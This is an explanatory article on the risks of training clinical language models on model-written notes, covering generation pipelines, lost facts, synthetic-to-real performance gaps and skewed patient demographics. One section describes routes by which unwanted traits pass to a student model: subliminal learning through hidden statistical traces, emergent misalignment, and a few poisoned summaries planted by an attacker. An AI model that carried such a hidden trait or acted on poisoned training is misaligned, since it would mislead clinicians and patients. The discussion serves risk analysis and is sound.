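# Risks of training clinical AI on notes and records written by language models

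## What synthetic clinical text is and how a model learns from it

Synthetic clinical text is medical writing about patients produced by a computer program, now usually a large language model. It includes notes, letters, messages and conversations. The program may invent the patient entirely or rewrite a real patient's note. Hospitals, companies and researchers use this text to build and test medical software when they cannot get enough real records, and some use it to train other language models. Those models then learn part of their medicine from another model's writing and can pick up its faults and recurring patterns.

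### Clinical notes and why they are scarce

*Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government guide, defines an electronic health record as a digital version of a patient's paper chart. It holds diagnoses, medications, allergies, vital signs, test results, images and billing information, much of it in fixed fields. It also holds free text, mostly clinical notes. A "history and physical" describes the patient's condition at the start of an episode of care, progress notes track it from day to day, and consultation notes respond to another clinician's request for advice. The discharge summary, written at the end, gives the reasons for the stay, the course of treatment and the instructions for afterwards.

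Notes matter to developers because they contain reasoning, doubt, timing, and who told whom to do what, all of which the fixed fields leave out. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) gives the example of an order to stop warfarin, an anti-clotting drug. The order may reach the patient as "don't take your blood thinner tonight", and a program that reads this sentence has to work out which drug it means, how long the patient should stop taking it, and whether the instruction still applies.

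Privacy law keeps most of this text inside the institutions that wrote it. In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects health information that identifies a person. HHS, the federal health department, describes two ways to release records from that protection. An expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the institution can remove eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, dates more precise than a year and most places smaller than a state. Identifiers are hard to remove from free text. "5/97" in a note could be a date or a ratio, and a doctor's account of a patient's history and way of life may identify the patient even after every name is removed. HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk and make the data less useful. In the European Union, the general data protection law puts health data in a special category and prohibits processing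 them except in limited circumstances, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Special Category Data*.

Research on patient records can need institutional approval as well as legal permission. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026), from the data science team of NHS England, which oversees the English health service, reports that this approval is often slow or never comes, and that anonymised data do not always satisfy the approvers.

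A developer who has clinical notes often also needs labels, such as the correct diagnosis code for each note or the urgency of each message. Clinicians have to supply these labels, which is slow and expensive. The carefully annotated collections of doctor–patient conversations that Apartsin and Aperstein list contain from tens to a few hundred encounters, all of them primary-care visits. Rare diseases and unusual drug reactions hardly appear in sets of that size. Such cases are also the hardest to release, because the patient may be recognizable. HHS gives the example of a woman who gives birth to an unusually large number of children at once, whom people who had seen press coverage could identify from the event alone. A language model will write a hundred labeled examples of rare cases on request, but they may or may not resemble real ones.

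### How a language model writes and how it learns from another

The generator is the model that writes the synthetic notes, and the student is the model trained on them. Many papers call the generator the "teacher" and the procedure "distillation". Generator and student each start from a base model, a pretrained model with its own set of weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. A trait is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as reassuring patients too readily or treating one group of patients differently from another. Experiments often use much simpler traits. For example, in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) instruct a generator that its favourite colour is emerald and measure how much more likely a student becomes to name emerald, or some other colour, as its own favourite.

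A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a note it goes through a loop, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out in general form:

1. The model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1.
2. The program around the model selects one token, either the most probable or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities.
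3. It appends that token to the text and goes back to the first step, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

A language model generates drug names, doses, turns of phrase and commas by the same process, so a tendency of the model can show up in the text as a medical fact. When Poulett and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to invent patients, it gave almost every one of them a penicillin allergy. The allergy is common enough that no single patient looked wrong. The team corrected this by drawing each patient's allergies at random, at the rates found in the national population, and adding them to the prompt.

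Fine-tuning means further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The training program feeds the student a generated note and looks, at each position, at the probability that the student gave to the token that actually comes next. It adds up a penalty, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\theta$ is the student's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns. The loss is large where the student assigned the generator's token a low probability. For each weight it is allowed to change, the program calculates which direction would reduce the loss and moves the weight a little that way. It then goes on to the next batch of notes. After a few passes through the set, the student assigns a higher probability to text like the generator's, and so writes such text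 more often.

Suppose many of the generated notes contain the words "Return to the emergency department if your symptoms", and the generator continues with "worsen" 70% of the time, "persist" 20% and "change" 10%. If the student starts with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, its average loss at this position, using natural logarithms, is 0.99. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.80 only when the student's probabilities are exactly 70%, 20% and 10%. The same holds at each position in each note, so with enough text, the student minimizes its loss by reproducing the generator's frequencies. In practice, it doesn't match them fully because the set of notes is finite and developers stop training after a few passes.

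The loss does not separate medical content from style. It treats a diagnosis and a conjunction alike, and it does not measure whether a statement is true or advice is wise. Sometimes content and style are hard to tell apart. For example, a note might tell a patient with a fever to come back if symptoms "persist" or if they "worsen". A patient whose fever stays the same should return under the first wording but may stay at home under the second. Either sentence would pass a clinician's review. A generator that favours "worsen" is slightly more reassuring than one that favours "persist", and only a count over many notes would reveal the tendency.

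A model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so adjusting them to fit discharge summaries better can also change its answers to questions that none of the summaries covered.

A model trained on another model's text can pick up enough of its style to show which model the text came from. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small older model, each on the output of one of five language models. They then tried to identify the source model from each copy's own writing. Comparing overall similarity of wording barely helped. Comparing the sequences of parts of speech that appeared often in the texts worked better. On summaries of biomedical research articles, this method identified the right model about 70% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

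The imprint can also outlast later training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Other groups had trained these models further, ten of them without new text from R1. Using only grammatical patterns, the method identified R1 from a pool of candidate teachers for all twelve. Jang and colleagues used mathematics and conversation prompts, and Wadhwa and colleagues used published research, so neither result comes from patient notes. But the training objective is the same for notes, and it would be surprising if generators left no such imprint there. A preference for certain sentence structures is harmless in itself, but it shows that students absorb regularities that nobody chose to teach and few readers would notice.

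Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* that researchers evaluate synthetic data for fidelity, utility and privacy, though few studies test all three. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data match real data in their statistical patterns and clinical relationships. Utility is how useful the data are for a task, such as training a model that must work on real notes. Privacy is the protection of the real patients behind the data, which can fail if a generator has seen real notes and repeats parts of them.

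### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital wants software to draft follow-up advice on when a patient should see a doctor again, which symptoms should bring them back sooner, and which medicines to stop or continue. Its data committee will not release real discharge summaries for training, so the hospital has a language model write 10,000 summaries of invented patients, each ending in follow-up advice. It then fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, on these summaries. A clinician will check each of the software's drafts before it goes to a patient.

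The case is hypothetical, but its scale is typical. Rao and colleagues reviewed 59 biomedical studies that used language models to make synthetic data, and most of the datasets had fewer than 10,000 items. Training without real notes is not unusual either. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) describes a model for assigning billing and diagnosis codes that was trained and tested entirely on synthetic charts.

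The hospital's choice of generator matters a good deal. The generator could be a large commercial model with no known relation to the student, or a version of the same 8-billion-parameter model that another team has already adapted to clinical writing. The second option is cheaper and keeps everything on the hospital's own computers, but it means the generator and student share a base model.

### Four routes from generator to student

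An unwanted trait in the generator can pass to the hospital's model in four ways, which differ in what someone could find by reading the 10,000 summaries.

- Wrong or skewed content. The summaries contain false statements, leave out necessary warnings, or describe some groups of patients by stereotype, and the student learns this along with everything else. A clinician can catch an individual error by reading. A skew such as the penicillin allergies takes counting.

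- Narrowing over repeated rounds. The hospital's model writes summaries, these enter the next training set, and the cycle repeats. If a complication belongs in one summary in 10,000, a set of 10,000 random summaries has a 37% chance of not containing it at all, and a student that never sees it will seldom write it for the next round. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy model collapse. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025), in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, warn that it falls hardest on rare diseases and small subgroups of patients, but their article concerns tables of health data and expressly leaves out text from language models.

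- Hidden statistical traces. A trait of the generator can slightly shift its choice of words or numbers in text that has no visible connection with the trait, and a student can acquire the trait from those shifts, a phenomenon known as subliminal learning. Reading the summaries would not help, since each of them could be accurate. Zhao and Zhong obtained the effect at the hospital's scale, with 10,000 examples per generator and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but with strings of numbers and other non-clinical material, and always with generator and student starting from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it between models with different starting weights as well, though usually much weaker, in models far smaller than the hospital's. That it would happen with discharge summaries is an inference.

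- Small amounts of harmful content. A few dangerous summaries, whether a malfunction or an attacker put them there, may change the student out of proportion to their number. The change may also spread beyond their subject: emergent misalignment is the name for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. Here the cause is visible in the text, but someone has to come across it. If 50 of the 10,000 summaries are dangerous and the hospital's clinicians read 100 at random, they have about a 60% chance of seeing none of them.

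## How generated notes are produced and where they are used

Methods of producing synthetic clinical text differ mainly in how much of the content comes from real patients and how much the model makes up. The simplest method is to prompt a model and keep its output. Rao and colleagues classed 74.6% of 59 biomedical studies from January 2020 to April 2025 as prompting. Another 20.3% fine-tuned a generator, and 5.1% built a specialised model.

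About two thirds of the studies used closed commercial models such as GPT-4, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. Rao and colleagues also found that many of the prompting studies left out the model version, the full prompt or the sampling settings, so nobody can now reconstruct exactly how those studies generated their text.

### Writing from an invented patient

A typical prompt describes a patient, names the kind of note and specifies a format. Some developers add worked examples, usually two to five, and some add passages retrieved from guidelines or medical databases. The model then writes a complete note, using its learned probabilities to fill in whatever the prompt left open, such as the patient's blood pressure or the names of the relatives who visit.

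Asclepius, a clinical language model from 2024, was trained on generated notes. Its developers took patient profiles from the medical literature and had ChatGPT expand them into discharge summaries. Because they used no hospital records, they could share the model publicly, but much of the clinical detail in the notes came from ChatGPT.

Prompting also lets a developer choose the label before the text exists. For one of their thirteen case studies, Apartsin and Aperstein had GPT-4o-mini write about 3,000 messages from patients recovering from a caesarean section. Each prompt specified the severity of the problem and a profile of the writer, so every message was already labelled. This saves clinicians from labelling the messages, but someone still has to check that a message labelled urgent describes something urgent. Apartsin and Aperstein warn that prompted text tends towards stock phrases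 and is sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

### Seventy invented NHS patients

A single note is fairly easy to generate, but a hospital stay produces dozens, written by different people about the same events, and they have to be consistent. Poulett and colleagues built a pipeline for NHS England that handles this in five stages, and GPT-4o writes most of the text.

1. Patient. Synthea, an open-source program that simulates fictional patients, supplies an age, gender and address in line with the UK population. GPT-4o adds details such as the next of kin.
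2. Admission. The program draws a reason for admission from a hand-picked table, according to the patient's age and sex. GPT-4o fills in the ward, current medicines and medical history, and a further request to the model estimates the length of stay.
3. Journey. GPT-4o lists the events of the stay, such as ward rounds and operations, each with a date, a time and a short summary. On long stays it often broke off partway, so a separate prompt looks for unfinished journeys and has the model continue. A validator, which is a model prompted to judge and correct another model's output, then rewrites any part that seems unrealistic. Only after this does GPT-4o add staff members, fuller descriptions and next steps.
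4. Notes. GPT-4o writes one note per event from the patient's details, the events so far and a template that a clinician helped design. Each member of staff has a writing style, such as terse or narrative, that stays the same throughout the stay. A second validator compares the note with the patient's details and the journey, and corrects anything missing or altered.
5. Finishing. A model inserts abbreviations, and an ordinary program adds typing errors at a rate set for each member of staff.

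The resulting dataset covers 70 patients, 50 adults and 20 children, with about 20 to 50 notes each. The team plans three levels of validation. Clinicians will review the Gold notes, the Silver notes come from the validated pipeline without that review, and the Bronze notes may come from newer models with no additional validation. The team has released only the Silver notes so far. Clinicians did read samples during development, and the team changed the pipeline in response. For example, clinicians pointed out that the notes left out warning symptoms that staff had ruled out, so the team added a step that selects the relevant symptoms for each admission.

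The validators can catch many errors, but both normally depend on GPT-4o. The second checks that a note is faithful to the journey, which GPT-4o wrote, so if the journey gives a patient the wrong drug, a faithful note will repeat the mistake. The first validator might catch the mistake, but it normally runs on GPT-4o too. Apartsin and Aperstein caution that a critic with the same weaknesses as the generator may approve its errors, and Rao and colleagues advise against using a generator and an evaluator from the same model family. Each validator also checks only one patient at a time, so neither could have caught the penicillin allergies described earlier.

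Poulett and colleagues ran out of time to add complicated stays, in which the first diagnosis turns out to be wrong or the patient catches an infection in hospital. They acknowledge that their notes may lean towards average cases. They mostly propose using the notes to test software, such as tools that write discharge summaries or assign codes. Average cases are enough for many of these tests, but a student trained on the notes would seldom see a doctor revise a diagnosis.

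### Starting from real records

A developer with access to real notes can ask a model to reword them while keeping the facts the same. The model has less to invent, and any existing labels still apply. But rewriting cannot add a disease that is absent from the original notes, and the model may drop or change facts. One team has rewritten about a million notes this way, and the next section covers its results. Data agreements also restrict which models developers can use. For example, users of MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database of de-identified hospital records, are not allowed to upload its data to closed commercial models.

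*Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* (Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at University Hospital Essen in Germany generated 75,000 discharge letters from structured records. The team drew diagnoses, procedures, laboratory values and medicines from the records of 41,175 patients, most of them with cancer. A program selected items for each letter and laid out the tables. Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model with public weights, wrote the narrative parts, such as the medical history and the course of treatment. The prompts contained no real discharge letters. The team used most of the generated letters to fine-tune MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, to extract structured data from letters.

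The team then tested the student model on 30 real letters. It extracted 93.0% of medications and 78.9% of diagnoses correctly, but only 61.3% of procedures. On synthetic letters, it had scored 0.99 out of 1 for medication names and doses. These scores are not directly comparable, because reviewers of the real letters marked an entry wrong if any part of it was wrong. But the large synthetic test had also shown that procedures were the weak point.

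A generator can also learn from real notes before it writes any. Rao and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Lu's team fine-tuned GPT-2 on real discharge summaries, each preceded by a label showing whether the patient later returned to hospital. The model could then write a new summary to match a given label.

In the best-known example, *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained GatorTronGPT from scratch on 82 billion words of notes from University of Florida Health, with identifiers removed, and 195 billion words of general English. To generate text, they gave the model the first 15 tokens of sections from an older MIMIC database and let it continue each one up to 512 tokens. They used about 8 million such openings, some more than once, to generate 20 billion words.

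The researchers trained GatorTronS, a 345-million-parameter model that analyses text rather than writing it, on only 5 billion words of this synthetic text. It scored slightly higher on all eight benchmark datasets than a model of the same design trained on about 90 billion words of mostly clinical text. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the generated notes are more varied than real ones, which are repetitive. The approach still depended on real notes, because the generator had learned from 82 billion words of them.

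Two physicians read 30 generated and 30 real paragraphs, mixed together. They recognised only 37% of the generated paragraphs as machine-written, and rated both kinds about equally for readability and clinical relevance. But both physicians found that the generated paragraphs generally lacked clinical logic. A hospital that judged generated notes by whether they looked real could approve notes with this flaw.

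### Simulated conversations

Training software to turn consultations into notes requires examples of both, and recordings of consultations are even harder to obtain than notes. Developers therefore have language models play the patient and the clinician. NoteChat, one of the systems in Rao and colleagues' review, starts from a note and generates a conversation that could have led to it. One module plans the conversation, others play the two roles, and a last one revises the dialogue.

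*ASCRIBE* (2026) applies a similar idea to Thai, a language with little clinical text available for training. It uses physicians' notes as patient profiles to generate consultations, then writes a new summary of each consultation so that text from the original notes does not leak into the training data. A small model trained on the results performed competitively without any additional real conversations, but simply mixing real and synthetic examples gave inconsistent improvements.

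Simulated speakers can stray from the facts of the case or contradict them. Apartsin and Aperstein mention another failure, in which the two models end up producing easy cases. The simulated patient volunteers the decisive symptom, which real patients often don't do, and the simulated doctor notices it.

### Large models that teach small ones

In some projects the notes are real and a model writes only the training questions and answers. Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, gave real discharge summaries to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. For each summary, the model wrote yes-or-no questions, questions with numerical answers, and questions the summary could not answer. It also supplied the answer, the supporting passage, an explanation and an estimate of difficulty. The team then fine-tuned Llama models with 8,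 3 and 1 billion parameters on more than 600,000 of these questions. A hospital can run these smaller models on its own computers at much lower cost.

On 23 questions about eligibility for a drug trial, asked of 100 real notes, the 8-billion-parameter student had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative cases) of 93.5%, compared with 88.7% for the generator and 84.0% for the student before training. On another set of real records, from a 2018 research competition, the generator still scored higher than the student. A student can beat its generator on a narrow task because fine-tuning trains it specifically on that task. In this case, the student became much better at recognising when a note did not contain the answer.

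The generator also returned to the same topics repeatedly. Its questions that could not be answered from a summary were commonly about body mass index or the results of a six-minute walking test. Of the 42,498 questions in the test set, 1,676 concerned creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Woo and colleagues had used creatinine as an example in the prompt for one type of question, but 1,151 of the creatinine questions were of other types, whose prompts never mentioned it. Each of these questions is reasonable by itself, but together they train the student on creatinine far more than anyone intended.

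A current medical model shows a more direct method. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Google, discloses several kinds of synthetic training data for a model with 4 billion parameters: 9,809 questions and answers about records simulated by Synthea, 497 laboratory reports produced from templates, and 33,882 synthetic health queries of the kind a user might type. None of the added datasets is a collection of model-written clinical notes. But the student also learned from larger teacher models, and it received more from them than finished text. At each position in the training text, the developers sampled 256 tokens according to the teacher's probabilities and trained the student to match the teacher's distribution over them. The loss has roughly this form:

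$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \sum_{v \in S_t} q_t(v)\,\log p_\theta(v \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled tokens at position $t$, $q_t(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ within that set, and $p_\theta$ is the student's. In the earlier example of "worsen", "persist" and "change", each finished note contains only one of the three words, so a student trained on finished notes needs many of them to learn how often the generator uses each word. With this method, the student can get all three probabilities from a single position.

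MedGemma 1.5 correctly answered 89.6% of held-out questions about the simulated records, up from 67.6% for the previous 4-billion-parameter version. On EHRNoteQA, a set of questions about clinical notes that was not used in its development, the score rose only from 79.4% to 80.4%. The tests differ in format, and the developers changed other things between versions, so the results cannot be attributed entirely to synthetic data. Still, the gap between the two improvements is a good reason to be wary of large gains on simulated records.

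Synthetic material can also accumulate across projects. The earlier MedGemma 27B had already been trained on the questions about simulated records when the Essen team fine-tuned it on Qwen's letters. A hospital that adapts the Essen model would be building on both kinds of synthetic data, but might know only about the letters.

### What the students do

Most of the models trained on synthetic text in Apartsin and Aperstein's case studies are small classifiers. They sort patients' messages by urgency, direct ambulance reports to the right department, or flag gaps in a nurse's handover. OpenAI models wrote the synthetic text in ten of the thirteen studies, so a quirk shared by those models could appear in software for different parts of a hospital. A classifier trained on skewed examples could rate urgent messages too low.

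Only one of the thirteen studies reports a score on text that real patients wrote. In that study, two reviewers labelled 5,000 medication questions from online forums, and GPT-4.1 wrote extra examples of the rare, dangerous kind to balance the training set. With the extra examples, GPT-4.1's own score at spotting dangerous questions rose from 0.78 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The other studies tested their systems on additional synthetic text, which cannot show how the systems would handle real messages.

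*Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and wider review, examined 94 papers published up to August 2024 and found a similar pattern. Adding synthetic text to real text helped in almost all cases, but synthetic text could replace real text in only some. The invented hospital in the previous section trains on generated summaries alone, which is the use that succeeded less often.

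### Model-written text in real records

A hospital can also train on model-written text without planning to. An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician edits and signs. Other tools draft replies to patients' messages. The signed text enters the record alongside notes that people wrote. When a research team later extracts several years of notes to train a model, it gets both kinds and may be unable to separate them unless the record marks which passages a model drafted.

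Apartsin and Aperstein say that scribes are now moving into practice, but they do not count the clinics that use them or the notes they draft. The amount of text hospitals produce gives some idea of the possible scale. Eryılmaz and colleagues report that University Hospital Essen alone writes about 140,000 discharge letters and 2.9 million progress notes a year. If, for illustration, a model drafted one in twenty of those progress notes, the record would gain 145,000 model-drafted notes a year, nearly twice the number of letters that the hospital's researchers deliberately generated.

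Unlike the synthetic notes described above, these drafts concern real patients, and a clinician has had the chance to correct them. But a busy clinician may change very little and leave most of the model's wording in place.

The University of Florida notes used to train GatorTronGPT date from 2011 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A team that collected notes from 2026 in the same way could not assume that people had written them all. Nor could developers assume this about the real notes they set aside for testing. If a language model drafted some of those notes, a model trained on similar text may score well partly because it has learned to read and write in the drafting model's style.

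## Errors, omissions and stereotypes in generated notes

A careful reviewer could find errors, omissions and stereotypes in the text of synthetic notes before training starts. Finding an omission requires comparing the synthetic note with a real one, and finding a stereotype, like the penicillin allergies, requires counting over many notes.

### What goes missing when a model rewrites a note

Rewriting should be the easiest task for a language model, because the prompt already contains the facts. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, using 4.6 million real notes (about 1.4 billion words) from the MIMIC databases. They used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), which are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. They prompted each model for a varied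 paraphrase in the high-quality English of medical professionals, and had it rewrite the notes once whole and once in chunks of about 150 words.

When the models rewrote whole notes, the new versions were shorter than the originals but had longer sentences. An automatic search for medical terms showed that the models tended to drop terms for medical devices and precise locations in the body, and to add general descriptive terms.

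To check the facts, the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 break each note into single claims, such as "the consolidation is on the left", and judge whether the other version of the note supported each claim. This gave two scores:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{s}{S}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{h}{H}$$

Here $S$ is the number of claims in the rewritten note, and $s$ is the number of those that the original supports. $H$ is the number of claims in the original, and $h$ is the number of those that the claims in the rewritten note support. Precision is therefore the share of the rewritten note's claims that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's claims that the rewritten note preserves.

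| Generator | Notes checked | Precision | Recall | Claims per rewritten note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All 25, rewritten whole | 0.90 | 0.59 | 68 |
| Llama | 5 long notes, whole | 0.90 | 0.31 | 101 |
| Llama | 5 long notes, in chunks | 0.87 | 0.79 | 297 |
| Mistral | All 25, rewritten whole | 0.97 | 0.81 | 105 |
| Mistral | 5 long notes, whole | 0.96 | 0.72 | 186 |
| Mistral | 5 long notes, in chunks | 0.94 | 0.78 | 251 |

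In Llama's version of a long note, about nine in ten claims would be correct, but more than two thirds of the original's facts would be missing. A clinician who saw only that version could not tell from it that anything had been left out.

Rewriting in chunks saves most of these facts, but it also adds false ones, because the model gets only 150 words at a time and fills in the missing context. Llama's precision on long notes fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, but the notes contained three times as many claims. Multiplying the averages gives about 10 unsupported claims per long note when Llama rewrote the note whole, and about 39 when it rewrote the note in chunks. A developer has to choose between the two kinds of error. If the notes will train a model to give follow-up advice, a missing warning and an invented one are both dangerous.

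These figures come from 25 notes, only five of them long, and cover two of the three generators. Gemini both extracted and judged the claims, and no clinician compared the notes in full. Liu and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. The three generators are small models from 2024, and a current large model might well lose less information.

One of the researchers, who has a background in medical informatics, sorted a sample of the errors and found that misread context was the most common kind. One rewritten note listed a follow-up appointment with a gastroenterologist instead of the patient's primary care doctor. Another recorded a likely stroke as confirmed by a scan. The rewritten notes also contained timing errors, such as describing a current smoker as a former one, and misread shorthand, such as a blood pressure of 142 recorded as a breathing rate of 142 per minute. Some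 details were invented. One patient had a test related to iron levels, and the rewritten note listed treatment with iron supplements.

Any clinician would recognize a breathing rate of 142 as an error, but a wrong appointment looks reasonable to someone who does not have the original. If the generator invented the patient, there is no original, so a checker can only look for contradictions within the note or compare it with the prompt.

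### What a trained model loses

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the omissions affect models trained on the notes. They trained classifiers for four tasks: predicting death in hospital, predicting readmission within 30 days, assigning a billing group, and assigning diagnosis codes from the international ICD-10 list. They trained and tested some classifiers on real notes, and each of the others on notes from a single generator.

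On the first three tasks, the rewritten notes worked about as well as the real ones. These tasks depend mostly on how ill the patient is overall, which was still clear after rewriting. Diagnosis coding is more demanding because the classifier has to pick several codes out of nearly 8,000, and a code may depend on a single clause. The F1 score for the assigned codes, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.56 with real notes to 0.52 with Mistral's and about 0.45 with those of the other two models. Liu and colleagues put the drop at 4 to 10%. With notes rewritten in chunks, the scores recovered to between 0.52 and 0.55.

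The team also checked fairness on the two risk-prediction tasks, death in hospital and readmission. They grouped patients by age (under or over 50), sex, and race (white or nonwhite). They compared how often the classifiers predicted the outcome for each group, and how often those predictions were right or wrong. Classifiers trained on rewritten notes did not differ significantly from those trained on real notes. This is direct evidence from clinical text that a generator need not add bias. Part of the reason may be that rewriting produces one note for each real note, which keeps the mix of patients the same.

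Both results apply to classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of text. If a generator drops most mentions of medical devices, the classifier learns to classify notes without them, and the test notes rarely mention them either. The score then shows how much useful information survived the rewriting, which is what Liu and colleagues wanted to know. They chose this design so that differences in writing style would not distort the comparison. But the design doesn't show how well a classifier trained on rewritten notes would perform, or how fairly it would treat different groups, on notes that doctors wrote.

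The team ran one test on only real notes, using a diagnosis-coding classifier trained on real notes plus Mistral's chunked notes. Adding the chunked notes barely raised the F1 score for all codes, from 0.564 to 0.570. For 391 rare codes, with only ten examples each in the dataset, the score nearly tripled, from 0.036 to 0.104, but was still poor. Rewritten notes can evidently help when the classifier is also trained on the real ones.

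### From synthetic notes to real ones

The gap between synthetic and real notes can be very large when a student has nothing but synthetic text to learn from. Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026), in *Measuring the gap*, studied it in de-identification, the task of finding names and other identifying details so that a hospital can remove them from its notes. Five language models wrote short notes of two or three sentences, each with one kind of identifier labelled. Another model graded the notes from 1 to 5, and highly graded notes went back into later prompts as examples. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models on up to 20,000 of these notes and tested them on further synthetic notes and on i2b2, a benchmark of real clinical notes. The F1 scores with the largest training set were:

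| Identifier | Synthetic test notes | Real i2b2 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.997 | 0.027 |
| Contact details | 0.998 | 0.103 |
| Date | 0.945 | 0.430 |
| Person's name | 0.875 | 0.304 |

The software is useless for addresses in real notes, although a hospital that looked only at the middle column would think the problem was nearly solved. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 20,000 notes barely changed the scores on real notes. Dates scored best, perhaps because they follow regular patterns that a generator can reproduce.

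Cornelius and Rinaldi then asked whether a developer could predict such losses before training. They calculated 24 measures of the difference, or drift, between training and test texts. One of the most informative was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

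$P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the frequencies of the word $w$ in the two collections. The divergence is zero when these frequencies match for every word, and it grows as they differ more. Its correlation with the loss in F1 was 0.54, which makes it useful as a warning but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Differences in capitals and punctuation predicted little of the loss. Developers need some real notes to calculate the divergence, but the notes don't have to be labeled.

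The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for longer and more careful synthetic notes, because its synthetic notes had only about 60 tokens each, while the real ones averaged 859. Models also lose some performance whenever they move to unfamiliar text. Those trained on real legal documents scored even lower than the synthetic-trained ones on clinical dates, names and contact details, though higher on addresses. Models trained on 20 to 60% synthetic notes, with legal documents making up the rest, generalised better than those trained on legal documents alone. Above 80% synthetic text, performance stalled or fell.

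### Who the invented patients are

When a developer asks a language model for a patient with a given disease and gives no other details, the model has to fill in the patient's sex, age and race. *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) tested this for 18 diseases, running ten prompts 100 times each per disease and comparing the generated patients with published US figures. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, GPT-4 described a Black patient 966 times out of 1,000 and a Black woman 810 times. For diseases that affect the sexes about equally, such as colon cancer, it mostly described men. The researchers warned about using such cases to train other models.

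*Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with seven open models from the Yi, Qwen and Llama 2 families, with 1.8 to 34 billion parameters. Each model wrote 1,000 records for each of 20 diseases, 140,000 in total. The team extracted sex and race from the records with a program and checked the results by hand. For each group, they subtracted the real US percentage from the generated one, and counted the group as over- or underrepresented if the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

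Leaving aside prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, which occur in only one sex, the proportions of men and women differed significantly from the real ones in at least 14 of the remaining 18 diseases for every model. The largest model in each family gave these percentages of women:

| Disease | Real US patients | Qwen-14B | Llama 2 13B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 74.1 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 97.0 |
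| Multiple sclerosis | 75.8 | 97.3 | 91.1 | 77.7 |
| Major depression | 63.3 | 98.5 | 84.8 | 44.3 |
| Huntington disease | 50.0 | 24.2 | 7.7 | 19.6 |
| Hypertension | 47.8 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Colon cancer | 42.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

When most patients with a condition were of one sex, the models in most cases made nearly all of their generated patients that sex. When the split was close to even, they usually wrote about men. None of the thousand colon cancer records generated by Qwen-14B described a woman, so a model trained on them would have no examples of women with the disease.

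Errors in race were less predictable. All seven models generated too few Hispanic patients, by 12 percentage points on average, but some generated too many Black patients and others too few. In the figures that Huang and colleagues used, Black people make up 14.7% of Americans with hypertension. They made up 77.2% of patients in the records from Yi-34B and 1.1% in those from Yi-6B, a smaller model from the same family. A developer who switched from Yi-34B to Yi-6B to save money would get a very different patient population from the same prompts.

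The larger models tended to exaggerate more, but this trend was not statistically significant. The smallest model is hard to compare with the others because more than a third of its records did not give both sex and race. No clinician reviewed the records, and the team did not try to correct the bias.

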